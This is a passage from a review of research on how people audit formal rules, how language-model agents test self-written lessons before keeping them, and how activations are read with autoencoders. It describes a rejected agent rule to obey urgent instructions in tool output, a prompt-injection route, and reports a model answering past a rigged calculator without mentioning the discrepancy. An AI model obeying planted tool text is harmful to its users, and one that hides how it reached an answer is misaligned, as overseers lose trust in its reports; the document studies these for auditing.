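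Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public. Siu and colleagues also recruited from research groups in formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify software and prove properties of it. Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

Everyone saw rules as raw formulas, as English text with indented lines, and as decision trees. Each rule set had 17 to 49 symbols. Siu says in an MIT News article (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

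On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 questions right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give an average of 10. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have averaged 15.

Participants tended to prefer the text version, but the format made no significant difference to how well they judged the rules. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main difficulty, since the text version had none. Neither the length of the rules nor the depth of their nesting made a significant difference, although accuracy fell slightly as both increased. All the rule sets were short, so these results are weak evidence about long ones.

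The quality of the rules did affect accuracy. Participants were right much more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong much more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reader who did this would approve the flawed rules above, because the trip along row 1 satisfies them. A guarantee has to cover every plan, and a robot with five choices at each of 40 steps has up to 5⁴⁰ plans, or about 9 × 10²⁷. One losing plan is enough to reject the rules, so a reader would do better to look for one.

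For an auditor, approving a bad system is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad system goes into use, while the good one can get another review.

Participants' confidence also did little to identify the correct answers, since they were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. If two such experts disagree about a set of rules, their confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

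### Twenty-five claims and no tests on people

Siu and colleagues also checked how other researchers support the claim that temporal logic is readable. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable", and found 38, of which 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach, but none built it into their methods. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

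"Researchers confuse the fact that formal specifications have precise semantics with them being interpretable ..." Siu told MIT News. The flawed rules above have an exact meaning, and a computer can check whether any given plan satisfies them, but that doesn't make their consequences obvious to a reader.

One search of one database will have missed some papers. Siu and colleagues describe several earlier experiments on how people read formal languages. In one, students on a specification course correctly interpreted symbols in a language called Z 89 percent of the time, logical implications 79 percent and incomplete operations 63 percent. All the earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues found used people with at least some training.

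### Making people draw the plans

If readers approve bad rules because they don't think through enough plans, making them draw some might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 new participants in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory with nearly the same title. The idea comes from active learning, a teaching method in which students work on problems instead of only reading or listening.

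The new game was simpler. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red robot, and it did not have to return home. Each participant judged ten rule sets, which were longer than before (43 to 97 symbols). The only two possible answers were that the rules always lead to a win or that they can lead to a loss.

One group read the rules and answered. The other two groups first had to draw plans on the map: three that obeyed the rules and won to approve a rule set, or one that obeyed the rules and lost to reject it. In one of these groups, software checked each plan and sent it back if it broke the rules. After three failed attempts in a row, a participant could give up and guess, but the guess counted as wrong.

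| Group | Accuracy | Average time | People who gave up on the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The accuracies and times leave out the people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues separately analysed four more participants, who thought aloud as they worked. All three groups did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but their accuracies did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent and had no clear benefit.

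The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that drawing plans with feedback could have lowered accuracy by as much as 6 percentage points or raised it by as much as 16. Even with a 16-point gain, people would still get about one answer in five wrong.

The task may have been part of the problem, because three winning plans are very weak evidence that no losing plan exists. In the capture-the-flag example, a participant could draw one plan that goes out and back along row 1, a second that does the same along row 5, and a third that goes out along one row and back along the other. All three plans obey the flawed rules and win, so the participant could then approve the rules. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing plans focused people's attention on a small part of what the rules allowed.

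Many people also misread the rules. Without feedback, 34 percent of participants' submitted plans broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 plans. But understanding the rules was not enough to judge them. People who wrongly approved a bad rule set were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. Some people must therefore have correctly rejected a rule set because of a losing plan that the rules did not allow.

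One participant described a better strategy. They imagined a robot that wanted to be tagged and, if the rules made that impossible, checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, might be better at this than experts in logic.

In the second experiment, unlike in the first, accuracy did not differ significantly between good and bad rules, so the evidence for a bias towards approval comes mainly from the first experiment. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the link between experience and confidence was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

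Guessing alone would raise the score from 33 percent in the first experiment, which had three possible answers, to 50 percent in the second, which had two. The rise from 45 to 65 percent therefore does not show that people got better at the task.

### Judging one behaviour at a time

In both experiments, participants had to judge everything the rules allowed. Other researchers have asked the easier question of whether people can tell what a rule means or whether one behaviour satisfies it.

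Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states and is an older relative of signal temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake, though some of the audience knew the logic.

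They asked students on an applied logic course, and researchers who had used the logic before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In this logic, the formula "if the red light is on, the blue light is on" applies only to the first moment unless "always" comes before it. About half of the 2021 students also misunderstood the operator "until". They thought "red until green" allowed the red light to stay on forever, but it requires the green light to come on at some point.

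Errors in writing a formula matter even if no one reads it. A verifier proves the formula exactly as written, so if the engineer left out "always", the proof may cover only the first moment of a flight.

Participants also decided whether particular sequences of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. They also found signs of the same bias, because people had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula than ones that satisfied it.

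Writing the rules in English doesn't remove these problems. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested a language of fixed English sentences, each with an exact logical meaning. A typical sentence requires that, at all times, "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". The participants, mostly computer scientists and engineers, looked at diagrams of a system's behaviour and decided whether each one satisfied a given sentence. The 26 who had never used the language were right 75 percent of the time, and the ten who had were right 79 percent of the time. Experience with formal logic predicted success much better than experience in writing requirements did.

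Accuracy was 99 percent for the simplest sentence and 53 percent for the hardest, where guessing would score 50 percent. Ordinary wording caused some of the difficulty. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" could mean that R must come on within two seconds and stay on, or only that it must come on for a while. In this language it means the first, except in a sentence that begins with "if", where it means the second. Henkel and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to an oversight in how the language was extended, which they noticed while preparing the study. An auditor who read both sentences as ordinary English would probably give the phrase the same meaning in each and misread one.

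### Trees, tables, text and networks

Decision trees are the usual example of a readable policy, and people seem to follow them fairly well when working out a single decision. Tables may be even better. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues found that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or written rules. Neither temporal-logic experiment tested tables.

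In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) tested 231 people on the policy of a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car and predicted what it would do in various situations. They then received the policy as a decision tree, a program, or one of two versions of a text, and made predictions again. Participants found text easier to use than the tree, but predicted the car's actions better with the tree.

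*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports an exception. People with little computer science experience predicted better with a simplified text than with the tree, so the best format may depend on the reader. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment also preferred text but did no better with it, so asking people which format they find clearest is a poor way to choose one.

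Very few studies compare rules with a network. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), 34 people calculated by hand what driving policies would do with given inputs. They worked with one policy shown as a tree, another of the same kind written as a paragraph of text, and a third shown as a small neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much faster with both the tree and the text. The tree and the text did not differ significantly. This is direct evidence that people can work out the output of small rule-based policies more easily than that of networks, although few auditors would try to work through a network by hand.

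A more realistic way to read a network is to use software that shows what the network responds to. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which people predicted the moves of a network that played Pac-Man. Those who also saw which objects on the screen had most influenced the network were right 58.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the others, and the difference was not significant.

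Newer work on readable policies rarely includes user studies. Kohler and colleagues scored readability automatically, and Ringer and Tokic leave user studies to future work. But Qian and colleagues ran one in 2026, in which 50 participants worked out which action the team's Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four situations, then rated how much they trusted the tree.

That study has several weaknesses. It tested one tree from one game and did not compare it with any other format. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in the paper starts by testing feature 13, so participants apparently saw a different tree. Because the tree's features have no names, a high trust rating would have little to do with how well the policy plays.

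### Solvers, training and a missing comparison

Defenders of formal rules can object that the temporal-logic experiments asked people to do a machine's job. If the winning condition is also written as a formula, a solver can search for a plan that obeys the rules and loses. It would quickly find the plan in which the robot waits at the flag, much as Z3 found a game of toy Pong that a decision tree loses. Formal specifications were originally meant for proofs of this kind, and the experiments don't count against such proofs.

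But anyone who makes this objection gives up the claim that the experiments tested, which is that people can use formal rules to judge whether behaviour is acceptable. Hurley and colleagues used a game because winning has an exact definition, which let them mark the answers. The game stood in for aims that are much harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". A solver can't search for plans that violate an aim unless someone has written that aim down.

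Hurley and colleagues propose dividing the work between software and a person. Signal temporal logic can measure how narrowly a plan satisfies a rule, so the software could generate a varied set of plans that only just obey the rules, and the person could decide whether each one is acceptable. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example plans next to the rules. Neither experiment tested this approach. In the feedback group, the software only checked plans that participants had drawn themselves. The approach seems promising because people judge one behaviour at a time better than they judge all of them at once. It would still miss any bad plan that the software didn't generate.

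Another objection is that the participants had little training. Most were new to formal logic, and all learned the game in a single session. Even the experts were probably new to this task, since people who work with formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. Hurley and colleagues note that most of the strong results for active learning come from courses that last a semester or longer. People who know the system well, such as aircraft pilots or warehouse robot operators, might also notice problems that others would miss.

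The experiments show that formality alone doesn't make rules readable, contrary to what many of the 25 papers had assumed. They don't show that trained auditors would do as badly as the participants did. But in the first experiment, familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy only slightly while raising confidence a lot, so training in logic alone is unlikely to be enough. Auditors would also need practice in finding plans that obey the rules and still go wrong.

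The experiments also can't show whether rules are better than networks for this purpose, because neither had a group that validated the same behaviour from a neural network. People given only the network's weights would probably do no better than chance, so even 45 percent correct with three possible answers is an improvement. A comparison with people who watch recordings of the robot playing would be more useful, since an auditor can do that without any rules, but neither experiment included such a group. Recordings might miss rare failures, but people who read the rules often missed failures too.

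## Language-model agents that test their own rules before keeping them

People who read formal rules often approve bad ones. An agent can instead follow a rule on many test tasks and see where the rule fails. Agents built on language models suit this approach because they can write a lesson in words, follow it for a while and then drop it.

These agents run a language model in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as clicking a link or searching a database, reads the result and chooses again. Its weights do not change. The agent stores what it learns in a memory of text or code, and a program copies relevant pieces into the model's prompt for later tasks.

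Three systems from 2023 established the approach. In Reflexion, the model writes a comment on each failed attempt, and later prompts include that comment. ExpeL extracts general insights from past attempts. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked as reusable skills. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise Reflexion for never checking whether a stored comment helped on later tasks, and ExpeL for rewriting its rules in place, which discards the record of how the old wording performed.

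### Untested lessons often hurt

Many agents now load "skills", short documents of instructions that sometimes have scripts attached. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a language model and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills written by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

With three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those instructions. Success rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. (On an earlier version of the benchmark, the loss was only 1.3 points, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).) Li, Liu and colleagues give three reasons: the second session sometimes never found the skills, writing them got in the way of solving the task, and some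 of the instructions were wrong but stated confidently. Only the last reason concerns the content of the instructions, so the losses probably exaggerate how bad the instructions were.

*FinSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar result for investment tasks, where an agent had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem. Self-written skills usually did not help. The skills might help more if agents tested and corrected them over many tasks, but the benchmark did not include this.

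Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They had six language models rewrite expert skills 30 times without running any task. Average success on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the last. To find out what the rewriting removed, they asked each model to write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence topic. The 30 rewrites preserved 84.2 percent of the expert's points that appeared in all ten of these skills, but only 23.1 percent of those that appeared in none. The models had been replacing knowledge specific to the expert with what they would have written anyway. When the researchers put the lost points from the second group back, the agents recovered most of the lost performance.

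An agent can learn things from experience that its model doesn't know, but the model may draw the wrong lesson. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play text games with hidden rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

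Keeping the original evidence can help. With the model Kimi K3, agents that kept complete records of earlier games did at least as well on every measure as agents that turned the records into lessons. With Claude Opus 5, however, the agents that scored best rewrote their own prompts between games.

Cui and colleagues show how much an agent's accuracy can depend on the way its lessons are managed. Their agent predicted whether the shares of five large US companies would rise or fall over five days. It was right 51.2 percent of the time with no lessons and 46.3 percent with every lesson it had written. Accuracy rose to 56.5 percent when language models kept a log of when each lesson had helped or hurt, switched off lessons with poor records, and wrote guidance on which to prefer. They tested this only on 2017 data, when the market mostly rose, and did not compare it with always predicting a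 rise, so the contrast between the two ways of managing lessons is more informative than the 56.5 percent.

That system evaluates a rule after the agent has started using it, so a bad rule can affect real decisions until enough evidence builds up. The alternative is to test the rule before the agent uses it.

### Lessons without clear conditions

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began with a preliminary study of what goes wrong. After each task, an agent wrote a lesson in whatever form it liked. They then compared the agent's scores with and without the lesson on four groups of cases:

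- the original task and slight variations of it
- new tasks that call for the same behaviour
- tasks that look similar but to which the lesson does not apply
- tasks the agent had already solved

Many lessons helped on new tasks of the same kind but hurt on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did much more harm than specific ones, both on these lookalikes and on tasks already solved. "Always fill in both dates" is broad, while "when booking a round trip, fill in both dates" is specific because it states when it applies. Errors also built up as the agent added more lessons, especially when it chose them only because they had improved its score on the original task.

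Broad and specific lessons may differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone does not show that breadth causes the harm. Tang and colleagues also added a narrower condition to lessons that were both useful and harmful, then tested them again. Some kept much of their benefit and did less harm, which is better evidence that breadth is the cause.

### One booking rule and three tests

Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), makes the agent state each lesson in four parts. One of their examples is a rule for booking flights:

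| Part | Booking rule |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The task is to book a round trip, and gives the origin, destination and dates |
| Behaviour change | Before searching, select "round trip" and fill in both dates |
| Expected effect | The search contains both dates and the round-trip setting |
| Verifier | A program that checks the booking database |

The agent adopts the rule temporarily and attempts a set of test cases with and without it. The verifier scores each attempt from 0 to 1. By default there are eight target cases, which the rule should help with, 16 falsification cases, which the program selects to break it, and 16 tasks that the agent already solves. Three statistics decide the outcome:

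- gain = the average change in score on the target cases
- failure rate = the share of falsification cases where the score drops or the expected effect does not occur
- damage = the average drop in score on the solved tasks, with any improvement counted as zero

The agent keeps the rule if

gain ≥ 0.03 and failure rate ≤ 0.05 and damage ≤ 0.01

Improvements count as zero in the damage figure so that a better result on one solved task cannot hide a worse result on another.

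The falsification cases come in four kinds. For the booking rule, they might include a traveller who wants to return "around the 12th" (close to the edge of the precondition), one who wants a one-way flight (outside it), one who wants to change an existing booking (a task the agent already handles), and one who gives two dates but wants two separate one-way tickets (a decoy). Taken literally, the formula would count even a correct one-way booking as a failure, because the expected effect of two dates does not occur. Presumably the program checks the expected effect only where the rule should apply.

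Here is the whole test with invented numbers, where the agent attempts each case ten times:

| Cases | Without the rule | With the rule | Statistic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new round-trip requests | 52 of 80 attempts succeed | 64 of 80 succeed | gain = 12/80 = 0.15 | at least 0.03 |
| 16 falsification cases | – | score drops on 1 case, the decoy | failure rate = 1/16 = 0.0625 | at most 0.05 |
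| 16 solved tasks | 160 of 160 succeed | 159 of 160 succeed | damage = 1/160 = 0.006 | at most 0.01 |

The rule clearly helps, but it fails the test because of the decoy. The agent can narrow the precondition by adding "and the traveller wants both flights on one ticket". The program then builds new test cases for the narrower rule, and the agent keeps the rule if it fails on none of the 16 falsification cases and still meets the other two limits.

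With 16 cases, a single failure exceeds the 5 percent limit. Even a perfect result does not show that the true failure rate is below 5 percent, which would take about 59 cases, as with TREPAN's leaves. A rule that fails on 10 percent of such cases would still pass this part of the test about 19 percent of the time.

Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter test, which adds a margin for chance, would limit the true rates with high probability. But with only eight target cases, the margin at 95 percent confidence is so large that no rule could pass, and their main test uses plain averages without it. The proof also covers only cases like those the program generates, so the test doesn't show how a rule handles a kind of lookalike that the program never produces.

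### Rules kept, narrowed and rejected

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the booking rule failed none of its 16 falsification cases and caused 0.6 percent damage, so the agent kept it.

Another rule, which had to be narrowed, told the agent to edit the existing calendar event instead of creating a new one whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". Its gain was 10.4 percent, but it failed on 3 of 16 falsification cases, for example when the user wanted a second event or only a different reminder. The narrower rule applies only when exactly one event matches and the user asks to change its time. It had a gain of 7.6 percent, no falsification failures and damage of 0.8 percent.

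A third rule told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. This helped on several target cases, but it would let anyone who could plant text in that output take control of the agent. The rule failed on 5 of 16 falsification cases. The program searches for a condition that separates a rule's failures from the cases it handles well to decide whether to try narrowing the rule. It found no clean separation here, so the agent rejected the rule.

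In one run, the agent kept 104 of 380 candidate rules. It rejected another 101 that a test of gain alone would have let into memory. On average, these 101 rules failed on 22.8 percent of their falsification cases, compared with 1.3 percent for the rules it kept. Since the average for the kept rules is above zero, this run must have used more than 16 cases per rule or a looser limit.

### Results against other memory systems

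The main test of performance was WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The table compares FGSE with three other ways of learning from experience. CER puts past experience into the prompt, ACE keeps a growing playbook of strategies, and A-Mem organises memories and links them to one another. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Language model | WebArena tasks solved | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates kept |
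|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.4 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| FGSE | GPT-4o | 39.2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| CER | GPT-4o | 36.7 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| FGSE | GPT-4o-mini | 38.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| A-Mem | GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 13.2 | 3.8 | 8.7 |

Regression damage is a loss of performance on tasks the agent had already solved. An update counts as harmful if it makes the agent worse on tasks left out of the tests.

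With GPT-4o, FGSE solved only 2.5 percentage points more tasks than CER, but its share of harmful updates was about a third of CER's. The language models tested are old, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The comparison also favours FGSE on falsification failures and regression damage, because FGSE selects its rules using those same statistics. The share of harmful updates is a fairer measure because it is calculated on other tasks. If 3.6 percent of updates are harmful, a memory of 104 rules would contain about four harmful ones.

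That share may be higher on some kinds of task. A breakdown by benchmark puts it above 3.6 percent on ten of 14 benchmarks, and as high as 13.1 percent on one that tests memory of long conversations. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless the breakdown includes rules that the test would reject.

Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.1:

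| Part removed or replaced | WebArena tasks solved | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Four-part rules (free-form lessons instead) | 35.6 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Target cases | 36.8 | 11.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Falsification cases | 37.4 | 18.6 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Solved tasks | 38.2 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Narrowing | 37.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
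| Verifier (a language model judges instead) | 36.7 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| Monitoring after a rule enters memory | 39.0 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

Without narrowing, the agent solved fewer tasks but kept only slightly more harmful rules, as expected, since it rejected the flawed rules outright. Replacing the verifier with a language model's judgement was much worse, letting through almost as many harmful rules as removing the falsification cases did. The method therefore works best where a program can check the result, such as a flight booking, and may offer much less protection for tasks such as giving advice.

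Even a verifier that is a program can check the wrong thing, and a rule that exploits such a gap would pass all three tests, much as the wobbling cart-pole controllers got a perfect score.

The tests also require a lot of computation. By default, the agent attempts 40 cases for each candidate rule, both with and without the rule, which makes at least 80 attempts. The reported experiments used about 555,000 calls to language models.

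### What a stated precondition adds

None of the three statistics requires a written rule. An engineer could train the model's weights on a completed task, run the same 40 cases before and after, and go back to the old weights if the new ones did badly. The engineer could also store the change as an adapter, a small separate set of weights, and remove it later without changing the rest of the model.

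A rule's precondition states when the rule should apply, and FGSE uses it to pick test cases that fall just inside and just outside that boundary. With eight test cases per rule, this exposed about twice as many bad rules as picking cases at random. A weight update doesn't state when it should apply, so someone testing one can look for tasks similar to the training task but has to guess which differences matter.

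The precondition also makes repairs more precise. The calendar rule needed only a narrower condition, and its instruction to edit the existing event stayed the same. The usual repair for a weight update is more training on the cases that went wrong, which may also change other behaviour. A calendar user could also see from the words "any request mentioning reschedule" that the rule was too broad, without running a test, whereas nobody can read weights in this way.

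A written rule is easy to delete, but deleting it can change how later rules perform, because FGSE tests each new rule with the earlier ones already in memory. The program would have to retest the later rules to check that they still work.

The experiments support part of this argument. Removing the four-part structure caused the largest drop in WebArena performance and roughly tripled the share of harmful updates. Without that structure, the agent still stored text, but in free form, so the result favours rules with stated conditions over vague ones. Tang and colleagues did not train any weights, so their experiments cannot show whether written rules are safer than weight updates that pass the same tests.

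### The model still has to apply the rule

Language models have to interpret a written rule, so it does not control an agent the way code controls a program. In FGSE, a small language model may judge whether a rule's precondition holds by scoring the situation from 0 to 1, and the rule applies if the score is at least 0.5. The main language model then acts on the rule's instruction. Either model may misread the rule, and a reader cannot tell from its wording when that will happen.

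Li, Liu and colleagues saw some agents acknowledge a skill and then not use it. In *Learn2Play Bench*, an agent running an inn correctly learned which guests could safely stay in which rooms, but it did not plan ahead and left a later guest without a safe room.

Guo and colleagues marked the passages in each expert skill that the model would not have written itself, and added a note in which they asked the agent to include those passages in its plan. They left the wording of the instructions unchanged, yet average success on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points. If emphasis alone changes behaviour this much, reading a rule is a poor way to predict exactly what the agent will do with it.

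Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that a skill that helps one model can hurt another. An owner who replaces the language model but keeps the old memory should therefore retest every rule, even though the wording of the rules has not changed.

FGSE deals with some of these problems by monitoring each rule after the agent adopts it. Whenever a rule applies, the program records whether the expected effect occurred, and it stops using rules that fail too often. Rules failed in 3.1 percent of uses with this monitoring and 10.6 percent without it.

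The test record may be more useful to an auditor than the rule. FGSE stores each accepted rule with its test cases, scores and later failures, so an auditor with access to the agent can rerun the cases and add new ones. These tests show only behaviour, so finding out whether the model used the rule to reach a decision requires other methods, such as reading its activations.

### Rules that experts approve and rules that fixed code writes

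FGSE has no human in the loop. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system in which an expert must approve every rule. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses fixed code instead of a language model to turn a robot's records into facts.

| System | What writes the rule | Check before use | What decides whether the rule applies |
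|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Language model | Three automatic tests | Language model or fixed code |
| Cui and colleagues | Language model | None, but later results can switch a rule off | Language model |
| Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues | Language model, from an expert's description | Coded checks, then expert approval | Fixed code |
| Qin and colleagues | Fixed code | None, but every fact links to its evidence | Fixed code looks up the fact and a planner decides how to use it |

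Agent Gym's example task is processing invoices. An expert who notices a mistake describes it in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule to correct it. Code then checks that the rule has a valid format, matches the expert's case, and does not match other cases by accident. If the rule does match other cases by accident, the model adds conditions, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts. After at most three rounds, the expert sees the rule, with a warning if it still matches other cases, and decides whether to approve it.

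The code checks only which cases a rule matches, and only on a sample, although Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues call this a guarantee of correctness. It does not check whether the correction is right, so the expert must. This is a weakness because people tend to approve bad rules, although a correction to one invoice should be easier to judge. Adding conditions can also make a rule too narrow. A rule that names one vendor may avoid every accidental match but miss the same mistake on another vendor's invoices.

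The system makes its rules easy to control afterwards. Fixed code decides whether a rule matches, so the same invoice always matches the same rules, though some corrections still use a language model to work out the right values. The rules act on the agent's output in a separate step, which preserves the original decision. A company can switch off a rule or restore an earlier version of the whole set. The published version covers only invoices, and Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues give no figures on whether its rules improve accuracy.

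In Qin and colleagues' main example, a robot fails to lift glass cups with 15 newtons of force but succeeds 12 times with 25 newtons. The code groups these attempts, counts the successes and stores a fact that recommends 25 newtons for glass cups. The same records always produce the same fact, which is stored with a confidence score and a link to the attempts behind it so that anyone can check it. In a simulation with 1,000 decisions per run, this memory reduced unproductive attempts by 79.8 percent compared with a simpler way of estimating confidence.

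Fixed code cannot produce a sweeping generalization, but it finds only the patterns its programmers planned for. It also doesn't test the facts it stores. If the robot has never gripped with 20 newtons of force, its records cannot show that this gentler grip would have been enough.

Qin and colleagues want robots to learn without losing their certification. They compute a code, called a hash, from a file that defines the certified robot, and they keep learned facts out of that file so that learning does not change the hash. This saves the owner from recertifying the robot each time it learns something. However, a matching hash does not show that the robot still behaves as it did when it was certified, so an auditor would have to check the learned facts as well.

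## Auditing a language model by reading its activations

An agent's written rules are only a small part of what it has learned. Most of the rest is in its language model's weights, and nobody has extracted a complete set of rules from a large model. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, calls it a surprising fact about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

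One obstacle is the amount of detail. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 active neurons on each token, by inneratom-ai's count. Reading a one-line label for each of them, at one per second, would take more than three days without a break for a single token. A rule set would also have to state how those neurons affect one another.

Another obstacle is the number of possible inputs, because TREPAN and L* work by submitting inputs to the network. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, nearly all of them gibberish, so rules that fit one sample of prompts may fail on another kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues recovered their programs from small transformers that had each learned a single task.

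Early researchers hoped to turn transformers into something like readable source code, partly so that they could anticipate problems a model might cause (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Auditors now mostly have the more modest goal of working out what a model's activations contain at a chosen point in a conversation.

### A dictionary of features

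A language model represents each token in a text as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to the values in that list. An auditor can record the list at any layer, but a single concept may be spread over many of its numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ fixed offset + s₁ × feature 1 + s₂ × feature 2 + …

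Each feature is itself a list of numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are how strongly features 1 and 2 are present. Training chooses the dictionary so that a few features add up to something close to the original activation. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test in which they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the calculator's 92 did. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it used the calculator.

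The dictionary is fixed after training, so it can miss concepts that were rare in the text used to build it. The labels are also short and separate, so a reader has to work out how they fit together.

### From an activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, produce paragraphs instead of labels. They use three copies of the same language model. The first is the target, the model under examination, and its weights stay fixed. Training changes the other two. One round of training works like this:

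1. The target processes a text, and a program records its activation at one layer for one token.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. It does not see the text that the target was processing.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers.
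4. The program measures the squared distance between this list and the original activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

This stage doesn't require people to supply correct descriptions, which is useful because nobody knows what those would be. The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

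Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from each activation to its reconstruction) / (average squared distance from each activation to the mean activation)

Suppose always guessing the mean activation gives an average squared distance of 0.5, and the reconstructions reduce it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

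When the researchers started with plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the increase from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### How FVE differs from fidelity

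FVE is stricter in one way than the fidelity of a rule list because, like Burger's skill score, it compares the result with a trivial guess. A description that does no better than guessing the average gets an FVE of 0, whereas a trivial rule can have high fidelity.

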